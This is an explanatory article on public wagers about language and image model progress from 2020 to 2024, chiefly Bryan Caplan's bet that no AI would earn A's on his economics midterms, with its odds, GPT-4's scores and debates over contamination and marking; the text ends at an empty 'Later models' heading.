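# Bets on language and image models that were lost, conceded or claimed early, 2020 to 2024

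## What were these bets, and what does it mean to lose one early?

A public wager on artificial intelligence specifies an ability and a date. The *yes side* bets that some AI system will have the ability by then, and the *no side* bets that none will. Between 2020 and 2024, several people used such wagers to argue about language models, which write text, and image models, which draw a picture from a written description (the *prompt*). Both kinds of model improved quickly, and in a few well-known cases the no side appeared to have lost within months of making the bet.

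Three of these bets left a long public record. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, bet in *AI Bet!* that no AI would get A's on five of his six latest exams. Scott Alexander, a blogger, bet a reader called Vitor that image models would learn to follow complicated prompts, and gave his own account of the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet against people who thought that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) might be only a few years off. Their bet depended on seven milestones, several of them scores on *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Barnett appears twice in the table, on opposite sides. Nine months after he offered to bet against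 fast progress, he bet Caplan that progress would be fast.

| | Economics exams | Image prompts | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes side | Matthew Barnett | Scott Alexander | Tomás B. (2026 bet); Nathan Helm-Burger (2030 bet) |
| No side | Bryan Caplan | Vitor | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu |
| Claim | An AI will get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms | The best image model will get at least three of five complicated prompts right, with ten tries at each | At least two of seven listed milestones will occur |
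| Date made | January 2023 | June 2022 | April 2022 (date of the offer) |
| Deadline | 30 January 2029 | 1 June 2025 | 1 January 2026; 1 January 2030 |
| Stake | $500 each way | $100 each way | $500 each way (2026); $500 from the no side against $1,500 (2030) |
| What happened | GPT-4 got A's on two midterms in spring 2023 | Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 and withdrew the claim; a model got all five prompts right in June 2025 | Both no-side bettors gave up and paid years ahead of the deadlines |
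| Concession or ruling | None on record; Caplan declined to concede in March 2023 | The judge, Gwern, found for Alexander after the test of 1 June 2025 | Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, Besiroglu on 23 December 2023 |

### The models

The bettors had particular programs in view, and the order in which these came out explains much of the timing.

- GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) continues whatever text a user types, a few letters or a word at a time.
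- DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, 2022) turns a prompt into pictures, and made ten for each prompt at the time of the image bet.
- Imagen (Google, 2022) does the same job, and produced the pictures behind Alexander's first claim of victory.
- ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) answers questions and requests in conversation. It got a D on Caplan's midterm.
- GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) is a stronger language model, and got an A on the same midterm.
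- GPT-4o's image generation (OpenAI, spring 2025) draws pictures inside ChatGPT, and follows long prompts much more closely than DALL-E 2 did.

These bets are all out of date now, as later results show. The ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B on law school finals in 2025. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a test in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra reached 98 percent on 50 unpublished, research-level physics problems.

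### How a public wager works

A bet on AI usually starts from a disagreement that can't be settled as stated. Caplan thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Vitor thought that following a complicated prompt required a real internal model of the world, and that systems like DALL-E lacked one. To bet on such a view, the two sides have to choose a *proxy*, a measurable event that stands in for the broader claim, and write down the *settlement criteria*, the conditions that decide who wins. Ideally, a stranger with no stake could apply these criteria and reach the same verdict as the bettors.

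A bet's terms seldom cover everything, so bettors often name a judge as well. Alexander and Vitor agreed on Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Caplan marks the AI's exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer named no general judge and relied on public documents, but it included a procedure for disputes over the vaguer milestones. For a robot that unloads a dishwasher, for example, the bettors would email the paper or video's first author.

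The deadline protects the no side, because nobody can show that a model will never do something. Without a date, the no side could lose but never win. With one, the no side has to wait until the last day to win, whereas the yes side may be able to win earlier, so only the no side can lose early.

Whether a bet can be won early depends on its wording. The benchmark bet is over as soon as two of the seven milestones have occurred. The exam bet requires an AI to sit six midterms, which can happen at any time up to January 2029. But Alexander and Vitor wrote that they would run their test *on* 1 June 2025, with the best model of that day. Read literally, those terms gave Alexander no way to win in 2022, however good the pictures were. His account of the quarrel that followed his first claim is all about the quality of the pictures, so perhaps neither he nor his critics read the terms that way.

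### What the odds imply

Odds state how much each side puts at risk, and from them follows the *break-even probability*: the chance of winning at which a bet neither gains nor loses money on average. Suppose that a bettor loses L dollars if he is wrong and wins W dollars if he is right, and that his chance of being right is p. His average gain is then

pW − (1 − p)L.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives

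p = L / (L + W),

which is his own stake divided by the whole pot. If he thinks his chance is better than that, the bet is worth taking. Some bettors print the figure next to the odds. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set $5,000 against $25,000 and gave an implied probability of 16.67 percent, which is 5,000 divided by 30,000.

Barnett and Besiroglu found takers at two different odds. With Tomás B. they bet $500 against $500 (1:1) for 2026, so each side needed a 50 percent chance of winning to break even. With Nathan Helm-Burger they bet $500 against his $1,500 (3:1 in their favour) for 2030. To break even, they needed a 25 percent chance of winning (500/2,000) and he needed a 75 percent chance (1,500/2,000).

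When Barnett announced the takers, he wrote that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but that he took it because the odds still gave it a positive expected value. Later, after scores jumped suddenly on one of his benchmarks, a set of maths problems, he put his chances of winning at about 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even figures, so by his own estimates both bets then had an expected value of about zero.

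Readers of the offer used the same arithmetic to object that a person could believe the forum post Barnett and Besiroglu were answering and still consistently turn down the bet. The post's author put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at more than 30 percent, but to take the bet, a person had to think the milestones at least 50 percent likely by 2026 or 75 percent likely by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30 percent chance should give the milestones a much higher one. That seems right, but neither side had argued for how much higher, so a refusal to bet was weak evidence of what a person believed about AGI.

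The formula also leaves out time. One reader objected that a taker of the 2030 bet would tie up his money for eight years for a return of 33 percent ($500 on $1,500), less than he could expect from an index fund. The problem is worse for people who expect a catastrophe, because they couldn't use winnings that arrived after it. The bettor who doesn't expect the catastrophe therefore sometimes pays first. In the Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan described a separate bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI, on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan gave Yudkowsky the money up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him if humanity survives past that date.

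### Meeting the criteria, claiming, conceding and paying

"Lost a bet" may mean any of four events: the facts meet the settlement criteria, the other side claims victory, the loser concedes, or the loser pays. A *concession* is a bettor's own statement that he has lost or will treat the bet as lost, whether or not the facts yet meet the criteria. Popular accounts do not separate these events. In April 2023, the Guardian's interviewer reminded Caplan that he had bet against any AI getting A's on five of six exams, and added "and now one has", although Caplan had by then reported GPT-4's results on only two exams.

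Caplan was already familiar with the distinction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, reprints a "Bettor's Oath" of his that treats admitting defeat and paying promptly as separate duties. In June 2016, just after the British voted to leave the European Union, the commentator Mark Steyn seemed to declare victory in a bet with Caplan about whether Britain would leave. Caplan (2016) answered that he now expected Steyn to win, but that the terms were not yet satisfied. If he had conceded then, he would have paid out on a bet he went on to win. Britain was still a member when the bet ran out, and Caplan won on 1 January 2020, according to Econlib, the economics site that carried his blog.

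A bettor also has a financial reason not to concede early, since conceding gives up any remaining chance of winning. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, from March 2023, Caplan gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of still winning the exam bet through luck. At $500 each way, he stood to lose $350 to $400 on average if he held on, compared with a certain $500 if he conceded. So on his own estimate, conceding early would have cost him $100 to $150, before counting inflation, which he noted was reducing the real value of what he might have to repay. A bettor who refuses to concede may therefore still agree that he is likely to lose.

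In the image bet, Alexander claimed victory over Vitor in September 2022, but withdrew the claim after professional graders credited Imagen with one prompt out of five. GPT-4o's pictures met the criteria on 1 June 2025, the day fixed for the test, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor therefore did not lose early. The Astral Codex Ten account ends with a request for the $100 and mentions neither a concession nor a payment.

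Barnett and Besiroglu did the reverse, conceding and paying more than two years before the nearer deadline without waiting for a finding that two milestones had occurred. Barnett conceded in March 2023, saying that he did not think he had lost yet but very probably would. Besiroglu conceded nine months later. One of the winners reported that both men had paid him. He had accepted the early settlement on the understanding that he might reverse it and return the money if events unexpectedly went the other way. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt had also conceded a bet, begun in a social media exchange in March 2025, on whether AI could write a paper fit for a prestigious mathematics journal.

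The exam bet is the one that newspapers reported as lost, but in the spring of 2023 none of the four events had taken place. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, then gave it 74 out of 90 on an exam he had never published, the best mark in the class. That made two A's, but the criteria require five out of six. Barnett did not claim a win, and wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure current AI could win the bet. Caplan did not concede, though he told the Guardian that losing was now a reasonable forecast and that he was hoping to get lucky. Metaculus' forecasting question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was still open in October 2024. Barnett had prepaid his $500 stake in January 2023, so Caplan was already holding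 the money.

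## What did Bryan Caplan bet on his exams, and did he concede?

Caplan and Barnett first disagreed about how to interpret ChatGPT's D on Caplan's midterm. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, from January 2023, describes Caplan's test of a claim by Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist at George Mason, that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan used his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm because he already had an answer key and a curve for it. He expected a C-, the grade he usually gives students who repeat some relevant slogans but understand little. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan concluded that Tabarrok was wrong, and the result strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts were showing off only AI's best output.

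Barnett thought the D was remarkable. Ten years earlier, he wrote, a computer usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics exam question, let alone a correct one. He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compared GPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games out of ten. Caplan had replied to Aaronson that a D was impressive in some sense, but that he couldn't get excited about it for now. The two men disagreed about what marks later models would get, so Barnett proposed a bet.

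### The terms

Caplan published the terms later that month. Barnett chooses an AI, and by 30 January 2029 Caplan gives it his six most recent midterms. The AI gets one attempt at each. Caplan marks its answers as he would a student's, and an A- counts as an A. If the AI gets A's on at least five of the exams, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500.

The A- rule is inexact. The scales that Caplan printed with his exams have one band for each letter and no separate line for an A-, and he calls the grades approximate. If an AI scored a point or two below the A band, people could therefore disagree about whether it had earned an A-.

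If Barnett suspects that an exam was flawed or that Caplan marked it unfairly, he can appeal to Tabarrok or to another economist they both accept. The arbiter can throw out the exam and substitute the midterm before it, but cannot change a mark. If the arbiter throws out more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back. The bet could therefore use as many as ten midterms. Caplan cannot appeal, presumably because he sets and marks the exams himself. Barnett had little reason to object to Tabarrok as arbiter, since Caplan had set out to test Tabarrok's optimism about AI.

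A clause on death or incapacity is harsher on Barnett, because Caplan's heirs keep the $500 if either man becomes unable to carry out the terms. If Caplan died in 2028, Barnett would lose his money even if AIs were already getting A's on the exams. Nobody else can mark the exams exactly as Caplan would, but the bettors could have agreed to cancel the bet in that situation. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan agreed to do that for a second wager with Barnett, on economic growth, in the summer of 2023.

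The terms also allow the test to take place on any date up to the deadline, but they don't specify who chooses the date or whether Barnett may try again with a newer model if the first one fails. The rule of one attempt per exam applies to "the AI", and a second model would arguably be a different AI. If there is only one test, Barnett has a good reason to delay it, because the models keep getting better. In March 2023 he wrote that he felt good about the bet with nearly six years left. If he waits, the test may use exams that Caplan has not yet written.

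### The prepayment and inflation

Barnett had paid in advance, so Caplan added that the terms had been "pre-adjusted to compensate Matthew for expected inflation", but did not explain what he had adjusted. When he mentioned inflation again in March, his readers argued about it. One had thought the stakes would rise with prices and called the bet unfair. Another replied that the bettors had allowed for inflation when they set the odds, so nobody would have to calculate a correction at the end. A third asked whether, in that case, the bet was still at even odds.

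The clause can bear at least three readings.

- **Fixed dollars.** If Caplan loses, he returns Barnett's $500 and adds $500 of his own, so he hands over $1,000 whatever has happened to prices. Barnett got his compensation in some other part of the deal.
- **Indexed dollars.** If Caplan loses, he increases the payment to make up for inflation since 2023.
- **Repayment only.** If Caplan loses, he pays $500 in total. The terms never spell out that he must also return the prepayment, so a very literal reader could stop there.

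Nobody would knowingly take the bet under the last of these readings, because at best Barnett would get his own money back six years later. Indexing doesn't fit well with the word "pre-adjusted", and it conflicts with Caplan's March 2023 remark that inflation was eroding the repayment, since an indexed repayment would hold its value. The most likely meaning is therefore fixed dollars.

After inflation, the bet was worse than even for Barnett. If inflation averages 3 percent a year for six years, prices rise by about 19 percent (1.03⁶ ≈ 1.194), and $1,000 in 2029 buys what $837 bought in 2023. Barnett therefore risked $500 to gain $337 in 2023 money, and needed about a 60 percent chance of winning (500/837) to break even. For an even bet at that rate of inflation, he should have put up about $360 against Caplan's $500.

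Since the published stakes are $500 on each side, it isn't obvious what form the compensation took. Caplan may have first asked for better than even odds and then dropped the demand. Or the compensation may be in the exam rules, which are fairly favorable to Barnett because he picks the AI, only he can appeal, and an A- is enough. Neither man has published the earlier drafts, so this is guesswork.

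Whatever Barnett received came at the start, so each further year of inflation makes losing cheaper for Caplan. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a later wager in which Caplan agreed to adjust the payment by the consumer price index, and to require payment and a public concession within three months of an unambiguous result. The exam bet has no such clause, so GPT-4's early results did not oblige Caplan to announce or pay anything.

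### What five A's out of six demands

One bad exam doesn't sink the AI, but two do. Let p be the AI's chance of an A on any one exam, and assume for now that the exams are independent, so that the result on one has no bearing on the others. There are six ways to miss exactly one A and one way to miss none, so the chance that Barnett wins is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

| Chance of an A on each exam | Chance of at least five A's in six |
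|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 74% | 51% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |

Barnett needs a model with about a 74 percent chance of an A on each exam to have an even chance of winning the bet. If that chance is 90 percent, he wins about eight or nine times in ten.

After GPT-4's first A, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If an even mix means a 50 percent chance of an A on each exam, the formula gives Barnett an 11 percent chance of winning and Caplan 89 percent. At even odds, Caplan needed only a 50 percent chance to break even. So he could expect AI to improve to the level of a strong student and still think he had an excellent bet.

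By then he had lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to between 10 and 15 percent. Working backwards through the formula gives a chance of between 88 and 91 percent that an AI chosen by Barnett would get an A on any given exam. His implied estimate for a single exam had risen from about 50 percent to about 90 percent within three months.

The six results are probably not independent, though, because one AI sits all the exams and Caplan marks them all. A model that gives him the kind of answer he wants will tend to do well on every exam. Suppose the best model in 2029 is equally likely to get A's 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. The average is still 50 percent, but Barnett's chance of winning rises from 11 percent to 44 percent. An even-odds bet would still have slightly favored Caplan. For very good models, the correlation lowers Barnett's chance instead. If a model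 is equally likely to get A's every time or 80 percent of the time, it averages 90 percent, but Barnett's chance of winning is 83 percent rather than 89 percent.

A single successful appeal can matter even more than this. If a model has an 80 percent chance of an A on each exam, Barnett has a 66 percent chance of winning. His chance rises to 85 percent if, whenever the model finishes with exactly four A's, the arbiter throws out one of the two failures and the model takes the next older exam instead. Barnett would have to persuade Tabarrok that the exam or the marking was at fault, which he may not be able to do.

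### What GPT-4 scored

Two people gave GPT-4 the labour economics midterm soon after the model's release. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, ran the exam and Caplan marked it. Barnett ran it separately and marked it himself, trying to match Caplan's strictness. The exam has six true-or-false questions, each with 2 points for the right verdict and 8 for the explanation, and two short-answer questions worth 20 points each. An A starts at 60.

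| Question (marks available) | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licences for car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
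| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and comparative advantage (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

The 73 Caplan gave GPT-4 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on four of the six true-or-false questions, up from ChatGPT's two. The largest gain came on the question about what happens to low-paid workers if prices keep rising and the government leaves the minimum wage unchanged. Caplan had called most of ChatGPT's answer nonsense, but he called GPT-4's almost perfect and took off points only because it confused a change in demand with a change in the quantity demanded.

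The totals in the last two columns are close, but the marks for individual questions are not. GPT-4 wrote different answers in the two runs. On the credit-market question, for example, it answered "false" for Gray and "true" for Barnett, and Caplan's key gives "true". Barnett also marked the short answers much more strictly than Caplan did. With only one attempt at each exam, this variation could determine whether a model near the edge of the A band gets an A. Barnett wrote that GPT-4 had got its A, but not by a huge margin.

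Caplan first thought that his January post, which contained the answers, was in GPT-4's training data, but friends told him it was not. He then tried an exam from Economic Problems and Public Policies (Econ 309), a new course that he had never taught and had no earlier exams for. Gray again ran the model, and Caplan posted the results on 3 April 2023. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, far above the 50 needed for an A, with marks of 10 to 15 on each of the six 15-point questions. Caplan headed the exam "Fall 2023" and listed an A range that goes up to 120 points, but these look like mistakes, and neither affects the grade.

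GPT-4's full-mark answer was to a question about a pandemic. If the government does nothing, the population loses 1,000,000 years of life. If it acts decisively, the loss is only 200,000, but everyone's quality of life falls by 1 percent for a year. The question asks how large the population must be before decisive action does more harm than good. GPT-4 worked out that action saves 800,000 life-years and costs 0.01 life-years per person. It set the cost above the benefit,

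0.01 × P > 800,000,

and found that action fails the test when the population P is above 80 million. That was also the figure in Caplan's key. He wrote "Perfect".

GPT-4 did badly on the question about car mechanics in every run. In the question, the government starts to license mechanics, but the quality of their work doesn't improve, and students must decide whether mechanics' wages will definitely rise. Caplan's answer is that they will, because licensing keeps some people out of the trade while customers want repairs as much as before. GPT-4 answered "false", arguing that customers may not want to pay more for the same quality and that demand might even fall if the public thought the licences useless. Caplan gave it 3 out of 10 and wrote that it had failed to apply basic supply and demand. Some readers objected to the question and others to the marking, but Caplan's marks are the ones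 that count for the bet.

GPT-4 could miss an elementary point and still get an A, because an A required 60 percent of the marks on one exam and 56 percent on the other. It scored 13 points above the first cutoff and 24 above the second. Caplan wrote of GPT-4, "This is the real deal," and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched Jesus's wounds.

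Neither bettor treated these two exams as the start of the official test. Gray had chosen when to test the model, and the terms let Barnett choose the AI. Even if the two A's had counted, GPT-4 would still have needed three more A's on the remaining four exams. A model with a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam would get at least three about 95 percent of the time.

### Did Caplan concede?

In the spring of 2023, Caplan gave up the argument behind the bet, which relied on the poor record of over-promised technologies. After the first A, he wrote that this reasoning had failed him. A few weeks later he told the Guardian that GPT-4 had advanced much faster than he expected, and that he now thought the economic effects would be a lot bigger and come sooner. He added that he had expected very little effect, so it could be ten times larger and still not be huge.

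In March Caplan wrote, "I'm not conceding the bet", and in April he was still hoping for luck. The Guardian's interviewer made a mistaken remark about five A's, and Caplan did not correct it in the published conversation, which the newspaper had edited and shortened. This may be part of why people remember the bet as over.

Some of Caplan's readers wanted him to pay at once. One wrote that so small a chance of winning was not worth the time, and that he should concede and learn from it. Another thought Caplan was too gloomy, and would have valued his side of the bet at up to 20 cents on the dollar, or 30 if he stopped asking exam questions about what particular authors think. Caplan had earlier refused to concede a bet over Brexit, which he went on to win.

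He also had an unbroken record to lose. By his own count in the Guardian interview, he had won all 23 of his bets that had ended, though Barnett counted 24. In *I Win My Long-Run Gas Price Bet*, Caplan credited his success to "numeracy and normalcy". He looks at the numbers and bets against people who announce that this time things are different. When he wrote about his winnings on Econlib in November 2016, a reader suggested that somebody who wins every bet has probably passed up many others he could have won.

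The arithmetic supports the reader's point. To have an even chance of winning 23 independent bets in a row, a person needs about a 97 percent chance of winning each one. At 89 percent, the figure implied by Caplan's expectations for 2029, the chance of such a run is about 7 percent. Either he had been lucky, or his usual bets were safer than this one, even on his own view of AI. His record was good evidence that he could spot exaggeration, but weaker evidence about a bet that depended on how fast a new technology would improve.

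There is no sign that he was hiding a loss to protect his record. When he announced the growth bet in the summer of 2023, he wrote that Barnett "seems likely to beat me on our current AI bet". He thought he would probably lose, but he still treated the bet as running several months after the two A's. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions prepared with his involvement, described him as never having lost a public bet. It also quoted his 2020 remark that he would almost surely lose one eventually, because he was going to keep betting.

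In July 2025, Manifold, a site where users trade on the answers to questions about the future, still listed the exam bet as open. Traders gave Caplan a 7 percent chance of winning, according to the related questions on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* By the formula above, that amounts to about a 92 percent chance of an A on each exam. The 7 percent was only slightly lower than Caplan's own estimate from March 2023, though the models had improved a lot since then. Perhaps the traders were allowing for the ways in which Barnett could still lose with a capable AI, such as strict marking, unusual questions or the clause on death.

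Caplan is not known to have conceded or paid since 2023, and there is no known test on all six midterms. An announcement in 2026 could have gone unnoticed, so his position today is less certain than his position in 2023. But the common account that he conceded the bet in 2023 overstates what happened.

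## Was GPT-4's A a fair measure of skill in economics?

Caplan accepted GPT-4's two A's as genuine, but many readers of his blog suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, that the questions suited a machine, or that the marking was arbitrary. Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, then gave GPT-4 an exam of his own, on which it got almost nothing right.

### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

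Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data contain the test questions or their answers. Caplan's labour economics midterm was at obvious risk of this, because he had posted it with the answers before GPT-4 came out.

GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the midterm, because its training data was probably too old to include it. A reader of Bet On It, Caplan's blog, quoted a test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September. When the testers gave it a problem's title, it could produce a link to the right contest without internet access. So GPT-4 had memorised some test material, but apparently none from later than September 2021, about a year before Caplan's students sat the midterm.

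GPT-4's mistakes are also evidence against memorisation. In Collin Gray's run, it gave wrong one-word verdicts on car mechanics and credit markets. If it had memorised Caplan's key, it should have got both right.

The Econ 309 exam was still the better test, because Caplan had never published it. A reader of Bet On It changed the numbers in the pandemic question. In his version, a ban on a harmful technology saves 732 life-years but lowers everyone's quality of life by 10 percent for a year. The ban therefore does more harm than good once the population passes 7,320 (732 / 0.10). Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the reader believed ran on GPT-4, replied that it needed more information. Gray then put the question to GPT-4 in ChatGPT and reported that it reached the right answer by the same steps as before. GPT-4 can't have memorised the answer, because the reader had just made up the question.

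The exam was unpublished, but GPT-4 may still have had help from Caplan's published work. One question named his essay on unpaid internships and the book that contains it. Another asked how Caplan explains why liberal Californians move to conservative Texas. One reader thought he could pass after reading seven random Caplan blog posts, and GPT-4 had probably trained on far more. A good memory for Caplan's opinions could therefore earn marks that seem to reflect economic reasoning. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, since the essays didn't contain the exam questions, and the students presumably had the same texts to study.

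### Questions about what an author said

GPT-4's only perfect scores on the labour economics midterm were for questions about what Paul Krugman and Landsburg had argued. A reader of Bet On It pointed out that a language model has an advantage over students on such questions, because it can draw on far more text than they can remember. He replaced the two scores of 10 with GPT-4's average on the other four true-or-false questions:

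(6 + 3 + 4 + 8) / 4 = 5.25

73 − 20 + (2 × 5.25) = 63.5

An A starts at 60, so GPT-4 keeps its A, but by 3.5 points instead of 13.

The same substitution hardly changes the other results. In Barnett's run, GPT-4 averaged 8 on the other four questions, so its total falls only from 66 to 65. On the Econ 309 exam, three of the six questions are about the views or findings of named authors. GPT-4 scored 38 out of 45 on those and 36 out of 45 on the rest. Recall of authors inflated the margin of the first A, but it doesn't explain either A.

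A broader version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that GPT-4 didn't need to have seen Caplan's exam because it had seen hundreds like it. Another reader remembered nearly all the midterm questions, in some form, from his own economics classes, and noted how much similar material is on the web. Students also prepare by working through old questions, so this doesn't make the A unfair, but the grade doesn't show how GPT-4 would do on questions where the usual answer is wrong.

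### The marker and the curve

Caplan knew he was marking a machine, and nobody else marked the same answers. If the bet biased him, it should have made him too strict, since he had $500 and an unbroken record at stake. But he was lenient in places. His question about inflation and the minimum wage asked for a labelled diagram and four to six sentences. GPT-4 couldn't draw the diagram and wrote twelve sentences, but Caplan took off no points for either.

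Barnett's marking is the closest thing to a second opinion. He stood to gain from a high score, but gave a lower total than Caplan. He also warned that he was not an economics professor and might have made mistakes. Because he marked answers from a separate run, it is usually impossible to tell whether a difference in marks comes from the marker or the answer.

The question about steel and meals is an exception, since GPT-4 wrote nearly the same answer both times. Students had to show how Mexican immigration makes American workers more productive, given that an American can produce 7 units of steel or 3 meals in an hour and a Mexican 1 unit of steel or 2 meals. GPT-4 compared what one American and one Mexican produce in an hour if each splits the time evenly between the two goods and if each specialises. Specialising changes their joint output from 4 units of steel and 2.5 meals to 7 units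 of steel and 2 meals. Both markers complained that GPT-4 had not explained how much of the economy is services, or that most services can't cross borders unless workers do. Caplan gave the answer 15 out of 20, and Barnett gave it 9.

Caplan deducted no points for another gap in GPT-4's answer, which didn't mention prices. When the two workers specialise, they produce half a meal less and three more units of steel, so they gain only if the extra steel is worth more than half a meal. Caplan's own answer uses a price of one meal for one unit of steel.

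GPT-4's total is 54, a B, if we take the lower of the two marks for each question, and 85 if we take the higher. No single set of answers earned either total, but the range suggests that the first A depended partly on the run and the marker. The Econ 309 result was much safer, at 24 points above the cutoff, though only Caplan marked it.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a later field experiment on language models taking a graduate economics exam, dealt more carefully with the problem of relying on a single marker. It used an AI judge that was not among the models taking the exam. When a question asked for an explanation, the judge recorded separately whether the final answer was correct, whether the reasoning followed a path equivalent to the reference solution, and whether the reasoning supported the answer. Caplan had given each answer a single mark that combined all three. A second AI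 judge independently regraded about 12 percent of the responses to check whether the finding depended on the grader.

Caplan's strict marking lowers the students' scores as well as GPT-4's, so giving an A for 60 percent or less is not as generous as it looks. GPT-4 would have come fourth in the first class and had the top score in the second, whatever the cutoff for an A. The time limit might matter more. A reader of Bet On It suggested that a long exam with easy questions favors a machine, because students run out of time and the machine answers everything. Caplan's posts don't give a time limit, so it's hard to tell whether this happened.

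Several readers also complained that the Econ 309 exam rewarded agreement with Caplan. One question asked whether funding an experiment on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, would make sense. GPT-4 answered that an experiment could provide useful evidence for policy. Caplan gave it 10 out of 15, partly because it had missed what he considered the real point, which was to convince supporters that the idea is misguided. If the readers were right, the mark on this question understates GPT-4's skill in economics, but the model may have gained marks on other questions by repeating Caplan's views.

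There is also some evidence from an economics instructor who was not part of the bet and posts as nickchk (2023). He gave GPT-4 two midterms from his introductory microeconomics course. It scored 90 and 95 percent, compared with about 80 for his typical students and 63 and 68 for ChatGPT. So GPT-4's good results in introductory economics were not limited to Caplan's questions or his marking. He warned that GPT-4 could still be confidently wrong on more advanced subjects.

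### Landsburg's exam

On Caplan's midterm, GPT-4 had earned full marks for explaining what Landsburg thought about immigration. Two days after Caplan posted the second A, Landsburg reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (The Big Questions, 2023) how ChatGPT and GPT-4 did on nine 10-point questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. ChatGPT scored zero, and GPT-4, which a reader ran for him, scored 4 out of 90.

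| Exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, labour economics | 31% | 73% | Three scored higher than GPT-4 |
| Caplan, Econ 309 | Not tested | 82% | None scored higher than GPT-4 |
| nickchk, first midterm | 63% | 90% | About 80% |
| nickchk, second midterm | 68% | 95% | About 80% |
| Landsburg, final exam questions | 0% | 4% | Median about 75% |

One of Landsburg's questions shows why the scores differ so much. A monopolist sells apples, and a competitive industry sells pears. An apple and a pear cost the same, and you would enjoy them equally. Which should you buy if you care about the gain to society?

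GPT-4 chose the pear, on the grounds that competitive markets are efficient and that monopolists charge too much and produce too little. These claims are standard economics, but the right answer is the apple. The gain to society from a purchase is the fruit's value to the buyer minus the cost of producing one more. The price equals that cost in a competitive industry, while a monopolist charges more. If both fruits sell for $1, the competitive industry's pear cost $1 to produce and the monopolist's apple cost less, perhaps 60 cents. The buyer is equally happy with either, so choosing the apple would save society 40 cents' worth of resources.

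A student who has learned that competition is good and monopoly is bad will therefore get the question wrong. Caplan's midterms had few questions like this. GPT-4 could often earn most of the marks by giving the standard account or the author's view, and Caplan gave partial credit for the rest. Landsburg usually gave no credit for an answer that missed the main idea.

The stricter marking explains only a small part of the gap. When GPT-4 got the verdict wrong on a true-or-false question, Caplan still gave it 3 or 4 points out of 10. At that rate, GPT-4 would have scored 27 to 36 out of 90 on Landsburg's exam, or 30 to 40 percent, about half of what his students typically got.

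Landsburg's test had faults. He turned graphs into equations for GPT-4 and accidentally left out assumptions that his students had been given. In his solution to a question about a grocery monopoly, he used the wrong monopoly price and calculated that four of 20 families would leave town. He later agreed with a reader's equation, which implies that 16 would leave. Readers argued at length about a question on free coffee for people waiting in line, and Landsburg accepted several answers that differed from his. These faults don't help GPT-4 much, because its answers usually didn't get far enough for these details to matter. On the grocery question, GPT-4 made the elementary error of stating that a monopoly sets its price equal to marginal cost, and it gave no number of families.

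Prompting made more of a difference. One reader got GPT-4 to choose the apple twice in a row by telling it to play the part of Landsburg, consider only this one purchase, and calculate the gain step by step. Landsburg suspected that GPT-4 had found his blog post, but the reader replied that it had no web access. After more trials, the reader concluded that only the last two sentences of the prompt, about the single purchase and the calculation, had made the difference. GPT-4 could evidently do the economics, but the prompt had told it which mistake to avoid, and the question mainly tests whether someone notices that mistake unaided.

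### Later models

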